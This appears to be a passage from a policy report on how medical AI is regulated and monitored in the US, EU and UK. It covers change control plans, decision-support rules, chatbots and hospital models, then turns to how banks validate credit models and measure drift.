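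These rules work well for a device that breaks, but less well for one whose performance drifts. If an update makes the program mark the wrong lung, a radiologist will probably notice within days. Suppose instead that a hospital buys new X-ray machines and the detector's sensitivity falls from 94% to 88%, so that it misses 120 of every 1,000 nodules instead of 60. Because the program always missed some, none of the extra 60 looks like a malfunction, and the hospital has no single event to report. *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring medical AI after sale, likewise argues that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture gradual decline because such decline is not a reportable event.

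After someone detects a serious fault in a device, the maker usually decides on a recall itself, but the FDA can order one if the device would probably cause serious harm or death. In a software recall, the maker may send out a corrected version, or tell hospitals to switch off a feature until it has one. Equipment rarely has to go back to the factory.

Policymakers disagree about how much more monitoring the FDA should require. In *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, a paper for the think tank Paragon Health Institute, Coleman (2025) proposes concentrating monitoring on devices that combine unpredictable output with a real prospect of harm, and leaving the rest to the general safety processes. This would save effort on low-risk tools. But "unpredictable" needs a careful definition, because the nodule detector always gives the same answer for the same X-ray and can still perform worse when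 the X-rays change.

Congress has asked the FDA to report on whether it needs new legal powers to oversee AI devices after they are sold. In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure how well these devices perform in real use.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

Makers usually correct drift by retraining the model on newer data. However, the FDA reviews a device at one point in time and expects it to stay much the same, so a significant change normally requires a new submission. A maker may therefore put off an update that would help patients.

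In 2022, Congress provided a way round this. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets a maker submit a predetermined change control plan along with its application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can later make the changes described in it without another submission. The FDA published final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers all three routes to market and recommends that a plan have three parts. For the nodule detector, they might look like this:

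- Description of modifications: the company will retrain the model to work with two further makes of X-ray machine. It states whether the update will install itself automatically and whether every hospital will get the same version.
- Modification protocol: the company sets out what data it will collect, which parts of the model may change, how it will test the result and what score counts as a pass. It also explains how it will inform users, watch performance after release and return to the old version if something goes wrong.
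- Impact assessment: the company analyses the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others. Retraining for new machines might, for example, make the program worse on the old ones.

The changes must stay within the device's intended use. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), from the law firm Ballard Spahr, describes some of the FDA's examples. A maker of software that assesses skin lesions could use a plan to support more smartphones, provided their cameras met a minimum specification. The maker could not use a plan to add heat imaging or to turn a tool for doctors into one for patients.

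The guidance is not legally binding, but a company must follow its plan once the plan is authorised. If it doesn't, the device may count as "adulterated" or "misbranded", and selling such a device is illegal. If a change fails the test set out in the plan, the company generally needs to make a new submission.

Another rule stops planned changes from entering the chain of predicates. If the company has updated its detector three times under its plan and a rival wants to use it as a predicate, the rival must compare its product with the version the FDA originally reviewed. This is because the FDA has seen the test results for that version, while only the company has checked the later ones. If the company obtains a new clearance for its latest version, that version can serve as a predicate too.

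#### An update that just fails

Suppose the plan allows an update only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is at least 90%. The company retrains the model and tests it on 200 confirmed nodules, each from a different patient whose images were not used to develop the model. The retrained model detects 188, or 94%.

A common way to calculate the interval is the Wilson method. If *p* is the share of nodules found, *n* is the number tested and *z* is 1.96, the lower bound is

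[*p* + *z*²/2*n* − *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*).

For 188 out of 200 this gives 89.8%, so the update fails. Finding one more nodule would have raised the bound to 90.4%. If the company had tested the model on 400 nodules and it had found 376, which is also 94%, the bound would have been 91.2%. The update would then have passed without the model being any better, because the larger test gives more evidence about its performance.

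The size of the test therefore matters to the company as well as to patients. A detector with a true sensitivity of 94% would pass this test 46% of the time with 200 nodules and 83% with 400.

The plan must also specify the statistical method before testing. The calculation above uses the usual two-sided interval, which leaves a 2.5% chance of error at each end. A company that put the whole 5% at the lower end would get a bound of 90.6% from the same 188 nodules, and its update would pass. Repeated attempts also make a pass more likely. A model with a true sensitivity of exactly 90% has less than a 2% chance of passing the 200-nodule test. But if the company trained ten such models and tested each on a fresh set of nodules, the chance that at least one would pass would be about 16%.

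Brown and Szewczyk note that the protocol should also include checks that the update has not worsened features it was not meant to change. In this case, the company would need a limit on false marks per X-ray.

An update to Fibresolve, an AI device that helps diagnose a scarring lung disease, followed much the same pattern. The device had reached the market through De Novo with a change plan attached. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the statistical targets for sensitivity and specificity set for the original. The developers made sure that no patient's data appeared in more than one of the training, tuning and test sets, and checked that the new version did no worse than the old one in particular groups of patients.

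#### Few makers use the plans

Such cases are still unusual. In *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (JAMA Health Forum), Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) examined AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of 794 (5.4%) had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The researchers could not identify the main obstacle, but it does not seem to be inexperience, since companies with differing levels of experience had obtained plans. One likely reason for the low uptake is that a company has to foresee its updates when it first applies, and then carry them out exactly as written. A company that expects to redesign its model within a year may gain little from a plan for retraining the current one.

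Use of predetermined change control plans may be growing, at least in radiology. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, which covers the period to April 2026, found 34 radiology AI devices with these plans, 22 of which the FDA cleared in 2025.

Outsiders can't see much of what the plans contain. In the JAMA Health Forum study, the public documents for 28% of the 43 devices with plans left out at least one of four basic elements, such as the list of changes or how the maker would notify users. The radiology review found no public summary that included continuous monitoring or the level of drift that would trigger retraining. The FDA reads the full plans, which may well contain these details. But the hospital that relies on the detector doesn't, so it can't tell how much worse the program could get before the maker has to act.

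### Guidance for the whole life of a device

A change plan covers only the updates that a maker has listed. In January 2025, the FDA published broader draft guidance, intended to recommend what an application for an AI device should contain and how makers should manage the device from design through to maintenance after sale.

The FDA had not finalized this draft life-cycle guidance by early December 2026. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put it on the "B-list", for documents the agency would publish if it had the resources. On 1 October 2026 the FDA moved it to the top-priority list for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). That list also includes a first draft of guidance on generative AI. The final life-cycle guidance may have a different title, because the FDA now writes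 "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in its official documents (RAPS, *FDA to refer to AI as 'super intelligence' going forward*).

The delay matters less than it would for a regulation, because even the final version will be advice. The binding duties in the United States are still the general ones for all devices, any special conditions for the device type, and the terms of any authorised change plan.

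### Two sets of rules in the European Union

In the EU, medical devices are assessed by independent organisations called notified bodies, which national authorities designate, rather than by a central regulator like the FDA. Once a notified body has issued a certificate, the maker can sell its device across the EU. The Medical Device Regulation places most software that informs diagnosis or treatment in Class IIa or higher, so the nodule detector would need this assessment. The maker has to present a clinical evaluation of its own device. It can use data from an equivalent product, but unlike in a 510(k), similarity is not the legal test.

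EU device law also requires more of makers after sale. They must collect performance data under a written plan and report any statistically significant rise in minor incidents that could affect the balance of benefit and risk. In principle, makers could have to report a rise like the 60 extra missed nodules, which no American rule requires anyone to report individually, but only if someone discovers and counts them.

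The AI Act's high-risk duties will apply on top of medical device law from August 2028. Both laws require risk management, technical documents and monitoring, but the AI Act adds more specific duties on training data, event logs and human oversight. Under EU guidance from 2025, a notified body can check both sets of requirements in one procedure, but the maker still has to meet both.

Industry associations wanted a single set of rules. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices from Section A to Section B of an annex to the AI Act, so that the high-risk duties would no longer apply to them directly. The European Parliament took up the idea in negotiations over the Act's 2026 amendment, but the deal of 7 May left it out, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. Device makers therefore have to prepare for both laws until the Commission uses its new power to reduce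 the overlap.

The move could still happen, because a separate reform of device law is under negotiation. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026) supports the aim of reducing duplication and cites makers that have cancelled products or are considering leaving the EU market. This evidence comes largely from the makers, and one of the paper's authors works for Philips, which sells medical devices. The evidence also can't yet reflect much experience of complying with the AI Act's high-risk duties, which haven't begun. It is better evidence that device law is slow and expensive than that the two laws together are unworkable.

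The overlap causes the clearest difficulty when a product is updated. The AI Act requires a fresh assessment after a "substantial modification", but exempts changes that the maker defined in advance. Device law uses a different test for significant changes, as *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains. The AI Act also doesn't specify how detailed the advance description has to be. A planned retraining of the nodule detector might therefore be exempt under one law and need a new assessment under the other. Freyer and colleagues report that makers often respond by selling a model that never changes, which leaves it exposed to drift.

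The proposed reform would add change control plans to device law. Freyer and colleagues welcome this but doubt it will go far enough, because such plans work only for changes a manufacturer can foresee. The plans do not suit a model that learns continuously from new patients, or an AI agent that looks up the latest research before it answers.

### The United Kingdom's review

Great Britain still uses device regulations from 2002, based on EU directives that the EU itself has since replaced. These regulations place some software in the lowest risk class, which lets its makers certify it themselves, although the same software would need a notified body in the EU. Northern Ireland follows the EU's newer rules. In June 2025, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency tightened the rules for Great Britain by requiring makers to monitor their devices under a written plan and report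 serious incidents within 15 days. The agency also runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which makers and officials work through the problems of particular AI products before those products reach general use.

To advise on the wider overhaul, the MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025. The commission's call for evidence drew 761 responses. Of these, 73% disagreed that the present framework was sufficient to ensure safety and performance, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). People unhappy with the rules are more likely to answer such a call, so the figure doesn't measure opinion in the health service as a whole.

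On 10 September 2026, the Commission recommended that hospitals introduce new AI tools in stages, with continuous monitoring, and that the MHRA be given stronger enforcement powers (MLex's *AI in UK healthcare needs slow rollout and close monitoring, report says* (2026)). For the nodule detector, this might mean starting in five hospitals and following up their patients for a year before other hospitals could use it. A fall in sensitivity at one of the five would then affect hundreds of patients instead of tens of thousands. But the Commission has no statutory powers, so unless ministers put this advice into law, a maker could ignore it and sell to every hospital at once without breaking any rule.

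## Which medical AI reaches patients without regulatory review?

Much of the AI that affects American patients never goes through FDA review. Congress removed some of it from the definition of a medical device, and the FDA has chosen not to enforce the law against some of the rest. General chatbots stay outside the definition because their makers don't sell them for medical use. Other AI writes clinical notes or helps insurers decide what to pay for, jobs that device law mostly doesn't cover.

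### Four tests for decision-support software

Clinical decision-support software gives doctors and nurses advice about a particular patient, such as which antibiotic to prescribe. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, this software is not a medical device if it meets four criteria. The developer judges whether its product meets them and does not have to ask the FDA.

The examples below come from the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), its guidance on how it reads the tests.

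| Test | Example that passes this test | Example that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| The software does not analyse medical images, signals or patterns | It uses one glucose result from the laboratory | It analyses readings from a continuous glucose monitor |
| It works with accepted medical information | It uses blood pressure and smoking history to estimate heart risk | It adds genetic variants with no established relevance |
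| It supports a health professional with recommendations | It ranks treatments for glaucoma | It gives its recommendations to the patient |
| The professional can independently review the basis of the advice | It shows how a patient's results match a named guideline | It predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours |

The first test keeps image-reading AI such as the nodule detector under device law. A program that works from the radiologist's written report can pass the test, even if it proposes a diagnosis. The test depends on the type of data, not on how much harm a mistake could do. A program that picks the wrong antibiotic for a severe infection could do more damage than one that mismeasures a harmless nodule, but only the nodule program is certain to be a device.

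Urgent alarms fail the third and fourth tests. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA officials, lists software that raises an alarm for stroke or sepsis as a device. Such software gives a specific diagnosis, and a nurse with minutes to act has no time to examine its reasoning. Congress also let the health secretary bring exempt software back under device law. The secretary must first invite public comment and find that the software would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

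### The January 2026 guidance

On 6 January 2026, the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on the four tests, and it re-issued the new version on 29 January. Under the 2022 guidance, a program was a device if it gave one specific answer instead of a list of options, or if it gave a risk score for a specific disease. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA has deleted both criteria from the guidance.

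A program that gives a single answer still fails the third test. But the FDA now does not intend to enforce its medical device requirements for such a program if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program passes the other tests. Its examples include software that recommends a specific antibiotic and software that estimates the risk of death within a year of a lung transplant.

Developers may struggle to tell whether their program needs review. A program that predicts future heart trouble can avoid review, while one that predicts it for the next 24 hours cannot, and Gonzalez and Newberger note that the FDA has not said what happens in between. It is also hard to know in advance that only one option is appropriate, and the FDA gives examples but no general method for deciding. Suppose a program recommends a single antibiotic for a patient with pneumonia. Whether another drug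 would work as well depends on the patient's allergies, kidney function and previous infections, and the doctor wanted help with that kind of question.

The FDA commissioner at the time, Marty Makary, said the changes were meant to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". According to the law firm Covington (2026), critics including the chairman of the Senate health committee had also argued that the 2022 guidance imposed conditions with no clear basis in the statute. They have a reasonable case on software that gives a single answer, since Congress wrote "recommendations" and did not mention lists. But if the FDA accepted that reading, it could have said that such software passes the third test. Because it relies on enforcement discretion instead, it can still change its mind, and developers are less certain about what they may sell next year.

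The FDA did not seek public comment first, which Gonzalez and Newberger call unusual for changes of this size. They think the agency had been too cautious about some low-risk software, but they worry about risk scores that nobody has properly validated.

### Can doctors check the advice?

The fourth test matters most, because the doctor's review of each recommendation takes the place of the FDA's review of the product. This works fairly well for a program that applies a published guideline, since the doctor can look up the guideline and compare it with the patient's results.

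Review by a doctor works less well as a check on a machine-learning model. Suppose a model combines 60 items from a patient's record and reports a 14% risk of a heart attack within ten years. The doctor can confirm that the recorded blood pressure is correct, but has no practical way to work out whether the answer should have been 7%.

The FDA recommends that developers describe the model's inputs, general method, data and validation results in plain language. A doctor can use this to judge how well the model has worked for similar patients, but not whether it has made a mistake about the current one. Gonzalez and Newberger interpret the new guidance as recommending less detail than the old, and they welcome the change for companies with proprietary algorithms. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) warns developers that the more of a "black box" a product is to clinicians, the greater the risk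 that the FDA will call it a device. That risk is smaller than it sounds because the developer submits nothing and the FDA may never look at the product.

The test also depends on what the developer intends. Software can pass by offering doctors a clear explanation, even if few of them open it. The FDA cites automation bias as a reason to exclude urgent decisions, but the doctors in the Pakistani trial had several minutes for each case and still did worse when the advice was wrong.

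### Blood pressure from a watch

The FDA relaxed its policy on wellness products on the same day. Congress had already excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. The FDA applies a similar policy to low-risk products such as fitness trackers. The dispute is over which measurements these products can offer.

In 2025, the FDA warned the wearables company WHOOP that its blood pressure feature was a medical device, because blood pressure was "inherently associated" with diagnosing disease. Under the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), a wearable can estimate blood pressure, blood oxygen or glucose without review if it is non-invasive, low-risk and intended only for wellness. It must not guide treatment or claim clinical accuracy. If its readings resemble clinical values, the maker must have validated them, but its own testing can be enough.

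The device may suggest that seeing a health professional could help, as long as it does not call the reading abnormal or name a condition. Gonzalez and Newberger expect this to confuse people. False reassurance may do more harm, because a watch that shows 125/80 to someone whose blood pressure is 160/100 gives no warning, and the person may put off a proper measurement. The FDA states that coverage by the policy does not show that a product is safe or effective. The agency also does not intend to check whether these companies follow the rules on reporting injuries and malfunctions, so it may never learn of such a watch.

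### The FDA's first step on generative AI

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper states that it is not guidance and changes no policy. In its announcement, the FDA (2026) linked the work to the Trump administration's aim of bringing innovative medical products to market faster.

The main proposal is to rank each function by how independently it acts and how serious a wrong output would be. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device is sold in return for close monitoring afterwards. Because nobody can test every question a user might type, the agency is considering assessments modelled on how doctors are examined and supervised.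 Companies that make the underlying models could also voluntarily file confidential information about them with the FDA.

Covington notes that the paper does not address which generative AI functions count as devices. Business groups want that category kept narrow. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks the FDA to exclude software that does not meet the legal definition of a device. The agency received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

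The FDA had not authorised a generative AI device by September 2026, MedTech Dive reports, but some patients can use one through the agency's TEMPO pilot. The pilot exempts selected digital health products from premarket authorisation while their makers collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone through an AI voice agent.

### Chatbots, notes, hospital tools and insurance

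Four other common uses get little or no FDA review. Other laws cover parts of them, but none requires anyone outside the company or hospital to test the AI before people use it.

| Use | Why it usually escapes FDA review | Main rules that apply |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer chatbots | Makers do not sell them for medical use | Federal ban on deceptive business practices; state laws on AI therapy and false claims to be a clinician |
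| Note-taking tools | Makers sell them for record-keeping | Federal privacy law; state laws on recording conversations |
| Tools hospitals build | Hospitals do not put them on the market | Federal anti-discrimination rule |
| Insurers' coverage algorithms | They inform payment decisions | Medicare rules; state insurance laws |

#### Consumer chatbots

An app sold to tell patients whether their chest pain is a heart attack would be a medical device. A general chatbot can answer the same question without review because its maker offers it as an all-purpose assistant. At an FDA advisory meeting in 2025, the AI ethics researcher William Agnew cited a study in which nearly a quarter of users of large language models had used one for mental health, according to MedTech Dive.

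States have started to restrict the clearest abuses. Illinois has banned AI therapy since August 2025, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Since January 2026, California has barred AI products from implying that a licensed health professional is giving the advice. Neither law sets an accuracy standard for a chatbot that discloses it is an AI and answers a question about chest pain.

A chatbot that does well on medical questions may still not help the people who use it. Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Nature Medicine*, randomly assigned 1,298 British adults to assess written medical scenarios using either one of three language models or their usual sources. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group, partly because users left out important details. The models were from 2024, and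 newer ones may be better at prompting users for information.

ChatGPT Health, a purpose-built health chatbot that OpenAI launched in January 2026, has also performed poorly on emergencies. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) tested it on 60 cases written by clinicians and collected 960 responses. The chatbot recommended care that was not urgent enough for 52% of the emergencies. Real patients would have described their symptoms differently and might have asked further questions, so this figure is not an estimate of how often people come to harm.

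#### Note-taking tools

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the note, which the doctor checks and signs. Lukac and colleagues (2025) tested two commercial scribes in a randomised trial with 238 doctors. One scribe cut the time spent on notes by 9.5% compared with usual care, and the other made no clear difference. Doctors reported occasional clinically significant errors.

Errors in an AI scribe's notes can spread to other software. If a scribe leaves out a penicillin allergy and the doctor misses the omission, an antibiotic program exempt from review may later read the note and recommend penicillin. American regulators generally treat drafting the note as record-keeping. NHS England's stricter 2025 guidance treats scribes that summarise conversations as likely medical devices.

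#### Hospital tools and the Epic sepsis model

FDA review applies mainly to products that companies put on the market, and in practice the agency has left hospitals to oversee the models they build for their own patients. Hospitals vary in how well they do this. Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals and found that 65% used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 61% had checked the models' accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked for bias.

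Most hospitals in the survey that used such models got them from the company that supplied their electronic records. The best-known failure was one of these models, Epic's sepsis model, which hundreds of hospitals had adopted without FDA clearance. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases. It raised alerts during 18% of all stays, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It also added little to what staff already knew, since only 183 of the sepsis patients it flagged had not received timely antibiotics.

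This was one hospital system using one alert threshold, but Epic made substantial changes in 2022, advising hospitals to train the model on their own data and reducing the model's reliance on antibiotic orders. The FDA now lists sepsis alarms as devices, and in 2024 authorised the first AI sepsis diagnostic, Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore. From January 2025, another federal rule required health-record companies to show hospitals how their predictive tools were developed and tested, but the health department proposed dropping that requirement at the end of the year.

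#### Insurers' algorithms and the care-management study

Insurers use algorithms to screen requests for treatment and to predict how long a patient will need care. A Senate investigation reported in 2024 that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating more of its process. The timing suggests that software caused the extra denials but doesn't prove it. Patients suing the company allege that it used a faulty algorithm to cut off nursing care, and that the company lost more than 90% of the appeals. That figure is not the algorithm's error rate, because patients who appeal tend to have strong cases. UnitedHealth denies that the algorithm makes coverage decisions.

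Private Medicare plans must base coverage decisions on each patient's circumstances, so an algorithm's prediction cannot be the only reason to end care. Since January 2025, California has required a physician or other qualified clinician to make any denial on medical grounds. But federal law largely exempts health plans that employers fund themselves from state insurance rules, and these plans cover most American workers with employer insurance. The California law also sets no minimum time for the clinician's review, so the review could be brief.

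Algorithms also select patients for extra help, including one used for care-management programmes that Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied in *Science*. They compared the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large hospital. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. The algorithm predicted future costs as a stand-in for illness, but the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The developer worked with the researchers on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the bias by 84%.

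Since May 2025, a federal rule has required healthcare organisations that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find decision tools that use race, sex, age or similar traits as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. The algorithm in the 2019 study did not use race as an input, so a hospital could search as the rule requires and still miss it. The rule's general ban on discrimination would still apply.

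### What recalls and accident reports miss

Evidence of failure is incomplete even for the devices the FDA does review. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database. Sixty of them (6.3%) had a total of 182 recall events. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of these events, and 43.4% of the 182 happened within a year of clearance, about double the rate reported for 510(k) devices in general.

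Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, specialty and period of clearance. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. The reason may instead be that large companies have more products in use and more staff looking for faults. The researchers counted a recall once for every device it covered, so one fault could add several events. The health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the figures.

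Evidence published in 2026 makes the link between clinical validation and recalls less certain. Among 903 AI devices authorised up to August 2024, those with no information on clinical studies had about 1.4 times the recall rate of those with published studies, but the 95% credible interval (0.84 to 3.52) includes no difference. Only 43 of the devices had been recalled, too few for a precise estimate. Safety reports did give some warning of recalls. Devices flagged by one tool for searching these reports had about 4.3 times the recall rate of unflagged devices, though that interval was also very wide (1.01 to 13.10).

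Most AI errors never reach the FDA's adverse-event database. Someone has to discover the harm, connect it to the software and report it, and cases are missed at each step. A missed diagnosis is easy to blame on the doctor who signed it off, particularly when the software only offered advice. As a hypothetical example, if missed diagnoses harmed 1,000 patients, and doctors discovered 300 of the errors, suspected the software in 30 and reported half of those, the database would receive 15 reports.

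The reports that do arrive often lack the necessary detail. Handley and colleagues (2024) reviewed 429 reports about AI devices and judged that 108 might involve the AI, while 148 did not contain enough information to tell. The database also doesn't record how often people use each product. Fifteen reports would be alarming for a tool doctors had used 1,000 times, but much less so for one used ten million times. The FDA generally has no reports from makers of exempt software, chatbots and scribes, because the reporting duty applies only to devices.

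## How do banks and trading firms check their models?

Banks mostly check their own models. A bank asks staff who did not build the model to look for faults, and government supervisors examine how well this works. No American authority has to approve a credit-scoring model before a bank lends with it, and under the EU AI Act, providers of credit-scoring systems will generally assess their own systems. Trading firms are controlled more directly, because binding rules require them to block certain orders before they reach the market.

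Banks check their models through a practice called model risk management. It took its present shape from *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve (the US central bank) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. American regulators replaced the guidance with a less prescriptive version in April 2026, though Management Solutions' *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management* describes the core of the framework as unchanged.

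### One credit model from inventory to retirement

Suppose a bank builds a model to score applications for personal loans of up to $20,000. The model uses 40 facts about an applicant, such as income and missed payments, to estimate how likely they are to default within a year, and turns this estimate into a score. The bank lends to anyone who scores at least 620.

The bank first enters the model in its inventory, a list of all models in use, in development or recently retired. The entry gives the model's purpose and inputs, any restrictions on its use, the people responsible for it and how long the model should remain valid. It also shows which models depend on each other. If the bank uses the loan score to work out how much to set aside for bad debts, an error in the score will affect that calculation too.

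The bank then decides how much checking the model needs. The 2011 guidance recommends more rigorous checks for complex models and for those whose failure would badly hurt the bank, and many banks apply this by sorting their models into risk tiers. The loan model decides on $500 million of lending a year, so it goes in the top tier. A spreadsheet that forecasts how many banknotes a branch will need might go in the bottom tier and get a short annual review. Because the tiers mainly reflect harm to the bank, a small lending model could be put in a low tier even if its mistakes seriously harmed the people it rejected.

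While building the model, developers test it on past loans that they did not use to train it. One common measure is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a lower score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random scoring would achieve 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The developers also try extreme inputs, simulate a recession and compare the model with simpler ones. If the loan model achieves 0.78 and a scorecard with only 12 items achieves 0.77, the bank may prefer the scorecard because it would be much easier to check.

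The hardest problem at this stage is missing data, because the bank learns whether an applicant repays its loan only if it made the loan. If it used to reject almost everyone with a short credit history, the few it accepted were probably unusual in some way, and the new model will learn from their records. Developers can buy data on how rejected applicants repaid other lenders. They can also approve a small random sample of people below the cut-off, which gives better evidence but costs the bank money when some default.

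Next, an independent team validates the model. It reviews the design and data, reruns important tests and changes the inputs to see how the score responds. Suppose the validators find that raising an applicant's income from $39,900 to $40,100 adds 45 points to the score. Such a large jump from a $200 change suggests that the model is unstable, so they send it back to the developers.

Once the developers have fixed the fault, a senior manager or committee approves the model for personal loans only. If the validators had found a serious problem that the bank could not fix quickly, the Federal Reserve and OCC would have expected the bank to withhold the model or tightly limit its use. The bank can make a temporary exception, but it should set a deadline for finishing the work.

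After launch, the bank monitors the model and reviews it at least once a year. Overrides, cases in which a loan officer disregards the score, are one useful source of evidence. If officers approve 300 people whom the model rejected, and these people default no more often than other borrowers, the model probably omits something that the officers can see.

When the bank eventually replaces the model, it first compares the forecasts of the old and new versions with what borrowers actually did. If the new version does no better, it needs more work. The bank should keep the old model's documents after retiring it, because loans the model approved will remain on the books for years. It should also make sure nobody can run the old code by accident.

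A bank that buys its model from a vendor is supposed to follow the same steps but may not be able to see the code. It then has to rely more on changing the inputs, comparing the scores with those of other models and tracking how its own borrowers repay. The 2011 guidance also recommends a contingency plan in case the vendor goes out of business.

### Measuring drift

Banks often look for drift with the population stability index, which compares the scores of recent applicants with those of the applicants used to validate the model. The bank divides the scores into bands and adds up the following for all of them:

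(actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share ÷ expected share).

Suppose the bank chose five bands that each contained 20% of applicants at validation. A year later, the shares have changed.

| Score band | Expected | Actual | Difference | ln(actual ÷ expected) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 20% | 30% | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| Second | 20% | 25% | 0.05 | 0.223 | 0.011 |
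| Middle | 20% | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fourth | 20% | 15% | −0.05 | −0.288 | 0.014 |
| Highest | 20% | 10% | −0.10 | −0.693 | 0.069 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | | 0.135 |

By the usual rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 means little change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a moderate shift, and anything higher means a large one. The bank's index of 0.135 is a moderate shift, so the bank should find out why it is getting more low-scoring applicants. It may have started advertising on a different website, or a local factory may have closed.

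The shift matters even if the model is still accurate. Suppose the bank lends to the top three bands, whose default rates are 6%, 3% and 1%. Its approval rate falls from 60% to 45%, and the default rate on its loans rises from 3.3% to 3.9%, because a larger share of its borrowers now comes from the band with the 6% default rate.

The index can also miss serious problems. If interest rates rise and every band's default rate doubles, but the same kinds of people apply, the index stays at zero. The index also doesn't show the direction of a shift, so it would still be 0.135 if the extra applicants were in the highest band instead of the lowest. In a small sample, chance alone can look like drift. With five bands and only 40 recent applicants, the index averages about 0.1 even when nothing has changed.

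The bank therefore also compares the model's forecasts with what happened, which is called back-testing. If the model predicted 330 defaults among 10,000 borrowers and defaults were independent, chance would usually produce between 295 and 365, and a count of 410 would need an explanation. The true range is wider because a recession can cause many borrowers to default at once. Back-testing a one-year forecast takes a year, so banks also watch early signs, such as how many borrowers miss a payment in the first three months.

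Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, is a binding US rule that does require checks of this kind. It lets a lender use age as a predictive factor only in a statistically sound scoring system that the lender revalidates periodically. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the rules under the Act. The commentary in its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) suggests looking at the delinquency rate in each score band or at population stability, but the CFPB does not specify how often to revalidate or how much drift is too much.

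### Effective challenge

The main principle of the 2011 guidance was "effective challenge", which the Federal Reserve and OCC defined as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. They wrote that it depends on incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus depends on loan sales has little incentive to reject the loan model, and one who has never worked with machine learning may miss its flaws. Even a competent, independent validator can achieve little if the head of lending can ignore the report.

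Supervisors could not judge from an organisation chart alone whether a bank's validators challenged its models effectively, so the guidance focused on results, such as a record of models that the bank had changed because of validation. If validators have approved 200 models without asking for a single change, their challenge is probably not effective.

The people who use a model can challenge it too, but the guidance warned that they are less likely to question results that benefit them. Loan officers who earn commission will complain when the model rejects a customer, but seldom when it approves one.

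The guidance was written for banks [sic]

Fintech lenders, insurers and asset managers also adopted the document. According to the compliance website RiskTemplate (2026), they used it because it was the most concrete one available. It probably also spread through vendors. Banks had to ask vendors for test results and known limitations, so a company that wanted to sell them models needed to keep such records.

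### The Bank of England's version

Regulators in other countries wrote similar guidance. MathWorks' *What Is SR 11-7?* lists several examples, including SS3/18, a British statement from 2018 on models for stress tests. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, replaced it with a broader statement, SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. SS1/23 applies to banks that are allowed to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need.

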